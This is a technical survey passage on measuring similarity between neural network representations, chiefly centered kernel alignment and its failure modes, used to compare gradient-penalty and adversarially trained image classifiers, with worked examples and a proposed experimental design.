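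Later experiments by Lunk and colleagues support the more general finding that adversarial training makes input gradients sparse. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and also measured public ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. In both cases, larger ℓ∞ training budgets made gradients sparser, but ℓ2 adversarial training did not. In their theory, the sparsity comes from an ℓ1 gradient penalty implicit in ℓ∞ training. If that penalty were enough to explain the sparsity, an explicit ℓ1 penalty should produce at least as much. However, the Swin-B network trained with a gradient penalty had fewer near-zero gradient values than the adversarially trained one.

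One difference from adversarial training is that the gradient penalty acts only at the images. Lunk and colleagues also trained networks with the nonlocal total variation, a penalty that searches the whole attack budget around each image. On CIFAR-10, these networks were slightly sparser and more robust than adversarially trained ones. Searching around the image may matter more for sparsity than whether the objective is written as a penalty, but this is a guess, because the two experiments used different networks and measured sparsity differently.

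In other respects the gradients are very similar. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edge strength at each pixel from the squared horizontal and vertical changes in the image, then correlated its logarithm with the logarithm of the gradient's size. Over 10,000 validation images, the average correlation was +0.57 for both robust networks and −0.44 for the ordinary one. Both kinds of training moved the network's sensitivity from flat regions to edges.

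This similarity does not mean that the two networks are equally robust or work the same way internally. To test whether attention to edges could itself produce robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B with a penalty that aligned the gradients of its class scores with the image's edges but did not limit their size. This network reached 76.8% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy, so the alignment alone gave substantial robustness. Its class-score gradients had a correlation of +0.61 with edges, compared with +0.56 for both the gradient-penalty network and the adversarially trained network, but it was 17 points less robust than the gradient-penalty network and 21 points less robust than the adversarially trained one.

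## What centered kernel alignment measures and where it fails

Comparing two networks' representations gives more direct evidence of how they work internally than comparing their input gradients. A representation is the set of activations that one layer produces over a set of inputs. Representations are hard to compare because a neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Training from different random weights puts features in different places and often spreads each feature over many neurons. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

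To compare a layer in one network with a layer in another, researchers usually run the same images through both networks and compare the patterns of similarity among the images. If one layer responds to two images in nearly the same way and to a third very differently, they check whether the other layer does too. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) turns this comparison into a score from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a way to compare neural networks.

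### The formula and a small example

Let X be a table with one row for each of n images and one column for each neuron in the first layer, and let Y be the same for the second layer. The calculation first subtracts each column's mean. XXᵀ is then an n × n table of inner products, which are large and positive for pairs of images with similar activations. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

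CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose layer X has one neuron, layer Y has two, and the centred activations for three images are these:

| Image | X | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −1 |

X's column has an inner product of −4 with Y's first column and 0 with its second, so the numerator is (−4)² + 0² = 16. The sum of squares is 8 for X's column, and 2 and 6 for Y's columns, which have an inner product of 0 with each other. The denominator is therefore 8 × √(2² + 6²) ≈ 50.6, and CKA is about 0.32.

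Without Y's second neuron, CKA would be 16/(8 × 2) = 1, even though Y's first neuron has the opposite sign to X's and half its size. CKA doesn't change when a whole layer's activations are multiplied by a nonzero constant, or when they are rotated or reflected together, which includes reordering the neurons.

Scaling one neuron more than another does change CKA. If only Y's first neuron doubles, the numerator rises to 64 and the denominator to 8 × 10, so CKA goes from 0.32 to 0.80. But if the next layer halves its weights on that neuron, the network still computes the same function.

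Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that invertible linear maps can change. They prove that a measure unaffected by such maps gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as images, and convolutional layers often have that many. They also tested how often each measure correctly matched corresponding layers across ten CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and different random starting weights. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with measures based on canonical correlation analysis, which largely disregard how far the activations stretch in each direction.

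### Why large directions dominate

CKA can also be written in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which a layer's activations vary. Let λᵢ be the sum of squares along component i of X, let μⱼ be the same for component j of Y, and let cᵢⱼ be the correlation between the two components over the images. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

Suppose each of two layers has two components. The first has a sum of squares of 100 and is identical in both layers. The second has a sum of squares of 1 and is unrelated to anything in the other layer. Only the shared component contributes to the numerator, so

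CKA = 100 × 100 / (100² + 1²) = 10000/10001 ≈ 0.9999

Centered kernel alignment can give two representations an almost perfect score even when half their features have nothing in common. For example, if the activations along the second component are typically a tenth as large as those along the first, squaring twice reduces their weight to a ten-thousandth of the first component's.

This is a serious problem for comparing ways of training a robust network. A feature that barely varies over ordinary images may still matter to an attacker, who can push it far outside its usual range. Suppose such a feature made the network vulnerable, and a gradient penalty removed it but left the high-variance features alone. CKA on clean images would hardly change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the penalty had no effect on the representation. Computing CKA on attacked images as well would help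 if the attack makes the feature vary more.

The high-variance directions may also be ones that any accurate classifier would have. Kornblith and colleagues found about ten shared directions in the last hidden layer of two CIFAR-10 networks, matching the number of classes. A high CKA score in such a layer may mean little more than that both networks separate the same classes.

### Deleting components that matter

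Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a representation they could delete before CKA showed a clear difference. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components.

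CKA crossed the threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation fits another after a rotation, crossed its threshold at about 85% deletion, with the probe at 70% accuracy. A version of canonical correlation analysis crossed its threshold at about 55% deletion, with the probe at 75%, but it failed a different test. It rated the seventh layers of two networks with different random seeds as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same network.

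The evidence from image classifiers is less damaging to CKA. Ding and colleagues compared CKA and Procrustes distances between layers of five small residual networks with differences in probe accuracy on CIFAR-100, and found rank correlations of 0.51 for CKA and 0.49 for Procrustes. Neither distance was useful for predicting how well 100 such networks would classify corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with average correlations of 0.04 and 0.06. Those networks differed only in their seeds, so there may have been too little variation to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to infer robustness from a similarity score on clean images.

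### A few images can decide the score

CKA can also depend mostly on a few images. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) examines large networks in which long runs of consecutive layers had CKA scores close to 1 with each other. A small group of images produced very large activations in these layers, all in a similar direction. These images had blue backgrounds in one CIFAR-10 network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed.

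The experimenters then left out the most dominant images and recalculated CKA without retraining the networks. Leaving out 10% of them removed the pattern in all three networks, and in one network 1% was enough. When a researcher compares one penalised network with one adversarially trained network, a low CKA score could arise because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white, a difference that a change of seed could also have caused. She should repeat the calculation without the images that have the largest activations, and with several seeds.

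CKA can be driven to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes, a result that *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) credits to Davari and colleagues (2023). Changing the activations for a single image can be enough to lower CKA sharply. Suppose the activations for 1,000 images all have length 1 and are spread evenly over ten dimensions. In a copy of this representation, one image's activation is moved 100 units in an eleventh dimension that the next layer doesn't use. The outputs stay exactly the same, but CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 to about 0.03.

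*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar test that shifted some of the samples. CKA fell as the shift grew, even though a flat boundary could still separate the shifted samples from the rest. So a CKA score, low or high, doesn't prove whether two networks work alike.

### Similarity inherited from the images

Two photographs with nearly the same pixels usually produce similar activations in an early layer, whatever the network has learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with two networks, each made by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. CKA between the first layers of these two networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although those two should have had much more in common.

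Their correction starts from K₀, the table of inner products between the images' pixels. For each layer's table K, they find the multiple of K₀ that best predicts K, subtract it, adjust the result to remove negative eigenvalues, and compute CKA from what is left. This lowered the score for the random networks to 0.43 and for the related ones to 0.72, putting the two pairs in the expected order.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and checked whether each pair scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 pairs passed with the corrected score, whereas either none or 28% passed with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, almost no pairs passed with either score. The correction can also remove useful information, because similar images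 may rightly have similar representations, and subtracting K₀ removes that similarity too. It is safer to report both scores, along with the score for untrained networks of the same design.

### Too few images

CKA is too high when there are few images and many neurons, even for representations that have nothing in common. This happens because the diagonal of each table contains each image's inner product with itself, which is always positive and usually large. The two diagonals therefore resemble each other regardless of what the networks have learned.

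The CKA between two layers of p neurons filled with independent random noise is about p/(p + n) over n images. With 1,000 images, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,000 neurons and 0.94 for convolutional layers with 16,384 activations. The random networks of Cui and colleagues reached 0.99 on just 20 images, so this bias may account for part of their score.

The standard remedy is an estimator by Song and colleagues that leaves the diagonals out. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 stand for a column of ones, so that 1ᵀK1 is the sum of all entries of K. The estimator is

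H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The first term compares the tables away from their diagonals, and the other two do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a debiased value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance would produce. Small negative values are possible. Nguyen and colleagues averaged H over batches of 256 images before taking the ratio, which avoids building one huge table and converges to the same value for any batch size.

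Even this version isn't exactly unbiased, because it divides one estimate by another. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and they analyse a related distance that does have one. Its square is ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the quantity that H estimates and each table is divided by its number of neurons. They also bound the variance of the estimate by an expression that shrinks as the numbers of images and neurons grow, however many dimensions the images have. However, this distance depends on overall scale. If one training method only doubles all activations, the distance changes but CKA does not. Xiong and colleagues don't recommend it over other measures in general.

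Their analysis also covers a second bias, which arises when an experimenter records only a sample of the neurons, as in brain recordings. A researcher who reads out every neuron in a layer and draws conclusions only about that layer doesn't need to correct for this bias.

### Other ways to compare representations

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, use three other measures alongside CKA. The first is the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates or reflects one centred representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

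d = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖_F

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. If one layer has fewer neurons, its matrix gets extra columns of zeros to match the other's width. Scaling both representations to a total sum of squares of 1 gives d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖₊, where ‖·‖₊ is the sum of the singular values. In the earlier example of one shared and one unrelated component, this distance is more sensitive than CKA to the unrelated one. The next table shows the effect of increasing the unrelated component while keeping the shared component's sum of squares at 100.

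| Sum of squares of the unrelated component | CKA | Procrustes distance d | Rescaled score, (2 − d)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives the general reason, which is that the effect of changing one component depends on the square of its variance for CKA but is linear in the variance for a score closely related to Procrustes. The two measures can't disagree completely, since *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity. Klabunde and colleagues report the rescaled score in the last column. With d defined as above, d is at most √2, so this score can't fall below 0.29, and a score of 0.5 means less agreement than it seems to.

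The second measure, nearest-neighbour Jaccard overlap, compares only small neighbourhoods. For each image, it lists the ten images with the most similar activations in each network, then divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share five images, the overlap is 5/15 ≈ 0.33. The score is the average overlap across all images.

This measure can detect differences that CKA misses. Suppose the shared component in the example above has one value for all 500 images in one class and another value for all 500 in a second class. The small unrelated component then determines which images within a class are closest. The two networks' neighbour lists would agree only by chance, with an average overlap of about 0.01, while CKA would still be 0.9999.

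The third measure, representation topology divergence, compares the shapes of the two sets of activations. It links images whose activations lie within some distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance, so that clusters merge and loops appear and disappear. The divergence is the sum of the strengths of the discrepancies between these features in the two representations. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not how similar two networks are.

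Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of the other with a small trainable layer, then measures the combined network's accuracy. This accuracy is easy to interpret, unlike a CKA of 0.8. But stitching can succeed even when the two networks share only the features needed for the task. For robust networks, the experimenter should also measure the combined network's accuracy under attack.

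The measures so far describe how networks respond to a given set of images, but they don't show which changes to an image barely affect a network's activations. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) address this with inverted images in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They start from random pixels and change them by gradient descent until they produce nearly the same activations in network 1 as a real image does. They then feed the real and inverted images to network 2 and use CKA to compare its two sets of activations. A high score means that the differences between the real and inverted images have little effect on network 2 either.

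For two ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, standard CKA was 0.967. With inverted images, the score was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. The networks gave the same prediction for only 52% and 35% of the inverted images, so the lower scores reflect a real difference in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues then chose inverted images that also changed the second network's activations as much as possible, and the scores fell below 0.1.

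Klabunde and colleagues, following Jones and colleagues, use a different version. They start from a photograph of another class and compare the two networks' activations on the finished inverted images. Starting from another class separates features that normally occur together, such as a dog's ears and fur texture. For ordinary networks, however, the finished image looks almost exactly like the starting photograph. The second network therefore receives nearly the same image, and the score may depend on whether inversion began with noise or a photograph. Inversion can also change how CKA relates to stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) computed both on inverted images and found that they could differ significantly.

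Another option is to examine small changes to a single image. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) calculate how each layer stretches or shrinks several such changes, including a slight rotation, a shift in brightness and random noise. The focus on small changes suits the study of adversarial robustness.

### Which measure to trust

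ReSi, a benchmark from 2024, tests similarity measures on networks that experimenters have deliberately made similar or different. Klabunde and colleagues cite benchmark results from that year in support of their four measures, which they describe as meaningful but sensitive to different discrepancies. It can therefore be informative when the measures give different results. For example, if CKA is high and the Jaccard overlap is low, the networks probably arrange the images similarly overall but differ in the details.

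The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this on speech in fifteen languages, using the acoustic properties of vowels as an independent standard for how a representation should arrange them. They compared trained models with simple spectral features that involve no learning. On average, the trained models matched the standard better by 0.0545 in rank correlation between distances. Choosing different vowels, but the same number of them, changed this gap by 0.146 on average. Raising the number of vowels from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005. CKA and Procrustes gave a gap with the same sign and a similar size.

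Comparisons of image classifiers usually involve thousands of images rather than a handful of vowel categories, so the effect is probably smaller. But Klabunde and colleagues also found that, for robust image classifiers, changing the dataset affected the results more than changing the measure. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on several sets of images, such as clean images, attacked images and images from another dataset.

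Khaous and Wisniewski also suggest giving the scores a scale by comparing them with the scores of untrained networks and of a perfect match. For CKA between classifiers, the score of two ordinary networks with different seeds is a more realistic upper reference than a perfect match. Suppose such a pair scores 0.95, an ordinary and an untrained network score 0.55, and an ordinary and a penalised network score 0.85. The penalty has then lowered the score by 0.10 beyond the effect of a new seed, which is a quarter of the 0.40 drop to an untrained network.

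## Comparing representations at matched strength

Adversarial training changes a network's representations a lot, and the change grows with the attack budget. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) measured this change with CKA on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. Their main CIFAR-10 networks were wide residual networks trained either on clean images or with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

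Cianfarani and colleagues first compared the layers within each network. In an ordinary network, the layers formed blocks, with high CKA inside a block and low CKA outside it. As the training budget grew, the blocks faded and distant layers became more alike. Making the network narrower had a similar effect, so they suggest that a larger budget makes the task harder and uses up the network's capacity. The trend also appeared with Procrustes similarity and a form of canonical correlation analysis. But Nguyen and colleagues had traced such blocks to a few images with very large activations, so the fading might only mean that adversarial training makes those activations smaller.

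Cianfarani and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones and found low CKA at almost every layer. But these networks differ in strength as well as training method. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.9% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 87.6%. They also compared the final layers of networks trained at several ℓ∞ budgets, and these scores show how much strength alone can matter.

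| Training budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 2/255 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 8/255 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Suppose a penalty produced the same network as adversarial training at 2/255. Its CKA would be 0.58 with the ordinary network and 0.73 with the network trained at 8/255. Someone who compared it only with the 8/255 network might attribute the gap to the method, although it would come entirely from the difference in budget.

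Representations change most in the first step away from ordinary training. Finlay and Oberman's network trained at 2/255 lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy, but the same budget here lowered CKA with the ordinary network to 0.58. If other networks behave similarly, then at low strengths a small mismatch in clean accuracy could correspond to a large difference in representations.

The scores of 1.00 in the table compare each network with itself, so they don't measure how much a new random seed would change the representation. Nanda and colleagues measured this effect for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. CKA in the last layer before the classifier was 0.967 between two ordinary networks with different seeds, 0.937 between two adversarially trained ones, and 0.536 between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. If the seed matters about as much for wide residual networks, it could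 explain roughly half of the drop from 1.00 to 0.87 between budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

Cianfarani and colleagues made one comparison at nearly matched strength. They trained one network against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and another against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1. The two networks had clean accuracies of 86.4% and 86.5%, and robust accuracies of 46.3% and 45.8% under the kind of attack each was trained against. The pattern of CKA between their layers looked much like that between two networks trained with the same norm. Networks trained against artificial snow or striped noise were less similar to the ℓ∞ network, but they also had higher clean accuracies, 90.2% and 93.1%. The kind of attack and the strength of training could both have contributed to the lower similarity.

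### The claim that robust networks converge

Jones, Springer and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarially robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations regardless of architecture, starting weights or training settings. They called this the modified universality hypothesis and supported it mainly with CKA on ImageNet. Taken literally, it predicts that a network trained with an explicit penalty and an adversarially trained network will have similar representations if they are equally robust.

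Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis with adversarially trained networks at several ℓ2 budgets. They used seven architectures on ImageNet-1k, four on its 100-class subset ImageNet-100, and seven on CIFAR-10. At each budget, they compared every pair of architectures at the last layer before the classifier, using CKA, Procrustes similarity, nearest-neighbour overlap and topology divergence.

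On ImageNet-1k, representations were more similar at larger budgets by all four measures. On ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only nearest-neighbour overlap was significantly correlated with the budget when the inputs were ordinary images. With inverted images, similarity rose with the budget on all three datasets.

The failure on the smaller datasets is evidence against a general law, but the networks in each pair had equal budgets rather than equal strength. At a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-161 had 83.6% clean accuracy and a ResNeXt-50 had 57.5%. Even without adversarial training, the two architectures' accuracies differed by almost 13 points. Klabunde and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with almost the same settings as the ImageNet ones, which probably suited some architectures poorly. Representations might converge more clearly among networks with similar accuracies.

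In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) compared ordinary supervised learning with two forms of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar representations. After adversarial training, each network represented clean and attacked images in much the same way, whichever form of learning it had used. They conclude that the representations move towards a universal set.

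That conclusion doesn't follow from this result alone, because each network's representations may change little under attack and still differ from those of the other networks. The clean-to-attacked score is still useful for a penalty network because it shows at which layer an attack starts to change the representation. In the ordinary networks of Cianfarani and colleagues, the early layers (up to a third of all layers on the ImageNet subsets) changed little, and CKA then fell to nearly zero by the end of the network. In the adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until about the last ten layers.

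### Similar representations, different predictions

Two networks with similar representations can still classify images differently. Klabunde and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images that two networks assign to the same class. Agreement on ordinary images fell as the training budget rose, even on ImageNet-1k, where the representations were becoming more alike.

The accuracies of two networks limit how often they can agree. If their accuracies are a and b, agreement can't be higher than 1 − |a − b|, because one network must be wrong on some images that the other gets right. It can't be lower than a + b − 1, the smallest possible share of images that both get right. The ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had accuracies of 69.8% and 75.8%, so their agreement had to be between 45.6% and 94.0%. At a budget of 3, their accuracies were 53.1% and 62.8%, which widened the range to 15.9%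 to 90.3%.

The upper limit therefore fell by less than four points for this pair, and Klabunde and colleagues found that observed agreement was generally well below it, so unequal accuracies don't force the networks to disagree as much as they do. However, the lower limit fell by 30 points, and agreement rose with robustness when measured by its position between the two limits. Klabunde and colleagues consider the lower limit unrealistic because networks tend to get the same easy images right. When comparing penalties with adversarial training, the simplest remedy is to match the clean accuracies first.

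They also compared the networks' representations of the images on which their predictions differ, since an average over all images might hide a difference concentrated there. At a budget of 3, the representations of those images were slightly more alike than those of the rest, as measured by CKA, Procrustes similarity and topology divergence. Nearest-neighbour overlap was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

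Finally, they replaced the last layer of each robust network with a new linear classifier and trained only that classifier for 30 epochs. The new classifiers were less accurate on clean images and somewhat less robust. Even so, they agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks did, and more often than ordinary networks, except in pairs that included the ResNet-18. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the final layer. But the new classifiers also shared one simple training recipe, which may account for some of their agreement.

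Similarity in representations and similarity in behaviour therefore need separate measurements. Agreement on clean images is one measure of behaviour, and the transfer of adversarial examples is another. Cianfarani and colleagues made adversarial images against an adversarially trained wide network and tested them on other networks. Adversarially trained networks of other widths kept 63% to 64% accuracy, and ordinary networks kept 73% to 79%. Cianfarani and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer in ordinary networks to their different representations.

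Accounting for clean accuracy removes much of that difference. For the narrowest networks, the attacked images lowered accuracy by about 18 points, from 82.4% to 64% with adversarial training and from 91.2% to 73% without it. For networks five times as wide, the drops were 23 and 16 points, so a modest difference remained.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by counting only images that every network classifies correctly before the attack. They report that adversarial examples can transfer better between robust networks with different architectures than between a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture. If the same test showed strong transfer in both directions between a penalty network and an adversarially trained one, the two would probably share many of their weaknesses.

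### Direct comparisons of what the methods learn

Lunk and colleagues compare adversarial training with their penalty on the nonlocal total variation. In one experiment, the inputs were points in a square, and both classes were equally likely in the middle, so different decision boundaries there fit the data equally well.

In this region, ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed individual training points. The penalty and adversarial training both produced short, smooth boundaries. With ℓ∞ attacks, parts of these boundaries ran parallel to the sides of the square, and with ℓ2 attacks they were roughly diagonal. The two methods therefore produced similar boundaries where accuracy alone did not determine the boundary.

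Lunk and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the sparsity of each input gradient g with the Hoyer score,

( √d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

where d is the number of pixel values. The score is 0 if every component has the same magnitude and 1 if only one component is nonzero. It averaged 0.12 for ordinary training, 0.22 for the penalty and 0.20 for adversarial training. A list of 3,072 normally distributed random numbers would score about 0.21, so the gradients from both robust methods were only moderately sparse.

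These results suggest that models trained with the two methods can learn much the same thing, but this penalty is an unusually favourable case. Unlike the input-gradient penalty, it uses attacked inputs, because computing it requires a search through the whole attack budget. The experiments also compare only decision boundaries and gradients, not hidden-layer activations.

The two Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues would be better candidates, because they nearly match in clean accuracy and gradient norm. Adversarial training with a slightly smaller budget would bring their robust accuracies closer together. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the networks' input gradients, not their hidden layers. None of the studies discussed here reports CKA between a penalty network and an adversarially trained one at matched robust accuracy.

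A CKA score for the two Swin-B networks would be hard to interpret. Both methods started from a pretrained network, and if the starting weights were the same, the final representations may be similar for that reason alone. Two networks trained by the same method from different pretrained weights might be less alike than these two.

### A design for the comparison

A better experiment would train adversarial networks at several budgets, for example 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12/255, and penalty networks at several values of λ. The experimenter would then choose a penalty weight that gives the same robust accuracy as one of the adversarial budgets, using the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches on each network. Repeating the comparison with networks matched on clean accuracy would show whether the result depends on the choice of match. Three kinds of reference score then make a CKA value easier to interpret:

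- The ceiling is the similarity between networks trained by the same method at the same strength with different seeds. Each method needs its own ceiling.
- The floor is the similarity between ordinary and robust networks.
- The scale is the similarity between adversarial networks trained at different budgets, which converts a gap in CKA into a difference in ε.

The CIFAR-10 scores of Cianfarani and colleagues can illustrate the scale. Suppose a penalty network has a CKA of 0.80 with the adversarial network trained at 8/255. The networks trained at 4/255 and 2/255 score 0.86 and 0.73, so linear interpolation gives

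4 − 2 × (0.86 − 0.80)/(0.86 − 0.73) ≈ 3.1

Measured by CKA, the penalty network is as far from the 8/255 network as one trained at about 3.1/255. But CKA also falls at larger budgets, and interpolating between 12/255 and 16/255 gives a second match at 13.1/255. These two budgets can't be distinguished from a single score, so the experimenter should compare the penalty network with the networks trained at every adversarial budget.

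Each network should have its own starting weights. Sharing them between methods makes a comparison of accuracies more precise, but it could make a penalty network's representations more similar to those of the network trained adversarially from the same weights than to those of another penalty network. Five networks per method give 10 pairs within each method and 25 between methods. Each network appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and an ordinary t-test would understate the uncertainty.

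A permutation test avoids this. The experimenter calculates how much higher the average similarity is within groups than between them, then repeats the calculation for each of the 126 ways to divide the ten networks into two groups of five. If the method made no difference, the true division would produce the largest gap with probability 1/126, about 0.8%. With three networks per method there are only 10 divisions, so the same result would occur by chance 10% of the time.

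The scores can also depend on when training stops. In large adversarially trained networks, Cianfarani and colleagues found that the later layers changed greatly after about 30 epochs, when the networks began to overfit. This instability didn't appear with TRADES. A penalty network might also be stable, so the experimenter should save networks at several epochs and check whether the result holds at each.

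Every layer needs its own ceiling and floor, since a score of 0.90 may be close to the floor in an early layer. How later layers vary also depends on the training method. Cianfarani and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks of different widths were similar in early layers and differed in the last block, whereas ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. Comparing only the last layer before the classifier could miss a difference that begins earlier, or exaggerate one found only in that layer.

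The inputs should include clean, attacked and inverted images. The experimenter should attack each network and run both sets of attacked images through both networks. These attacks must be as strong as those used to measure robust accuracy, because a weak attack could leave the penalty network's representation almost unchanged and make the network look more stable than it is.

A ceiling measured on one kind of image can't be used for another. On inverted images that began as random pixels, Nanda and colleagues found scores of 0.93 and 0.94 between two adversarially trained networks and 0.61 and 0.56 between two ordinary ones. On clean images, the ordinary pair had scored higher than the adversarially trained pair.

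The score can also depend on which network the inverted images were made for. In a comparison of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, the score was 0.51 on images made for the adversarial network, and the two networks gave the same class to 56% of them. On images made for the ordinary network, the score was 0.41 and the networks agreed on 14%. A penalty network would be an interesting test, because its training controls the slope at the training images, while inversion starts far from them. It might behave like the adversarial network near photographs and like the ordinary network elsewhere.

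More than one measure is necessary, and at least one should examine small changes to individual images, as Kvinge and colleagues do. They use the stable rank to estimate how many independent directions remain after each layer. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 19 if all 19 changes in a set stay independent and equally large, and 1 if one dominates completely.

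An ordinary ResNet-50 quickly collapsed random noise but preserved meaningful changes such as small rotations and shifts in colour. As the adversarial training budget grew, the network preserved noise directions more and these meaningful directions less. An input-gradient penalty acts directly on the response to tiny changes, so it would be worth testing whether the penalty has the same side effect.

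### Reading a set of scores

The scores in the next table are invented. They are CKA scores for the last layer before the classifier, averaged over five networks of each kind. Scores between networks of the same kind compare different seeds. The penalty network has the same robust accuracy as the adversarial network trained at 6/255, and their clean accuracies are within half a point of each other. Changing the seeds typically changes a score by about 0.01.

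| Network | CKA with adversarial, 8/255 | CKA with penalty | CKA with penalty, attacked images | Same predictions as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 84% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 87% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Adversarial, 6/255 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 87% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 86% |
| Penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 89% |

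The penalty changed the representation at this layer. Two networks trained with the penalty have a CKA of 0.93 with each other but only 0.36 with ordinary networks. This rules out the penalty having made the network robust while leaving this layer mostly unchanged.

If an experimenter had trained adversarially only at 8/255, that network's CKA with the penalty network would have been 0.87, which is 0.07 below the adversarial ceiling of 0.94. An adversarial network trained at 4/255 also has a CKA of 0.87 with the 8/255 network, so a difference in strength could explain the entire gap.

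The full column makes that explanation unlikely. If the penalty network were equivalent to an adversarial network at some budget, its CKA with that network should be about 0.93. But the highest score at any budget tested is 0.89, at the matched budget of 6/255. Even this smallest gap, about 0.04, is four times the typical effect of changing the seed, and the permutation test could confirm that it isn't due to chance.

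The first column helps gauge the size of this gap. A drop of 0.04 from the ceiling of 0.94 gives 0.90, which falls between the scores for 6/255 and 4/255, at a budget of about 5.2/255. Changing the method at matched strength therefore moves the representation about as far as lowering the adversarial budget from 8/255 to 5.2/255. This difference is moderate and much smaller than the one between either method and ordinary training.

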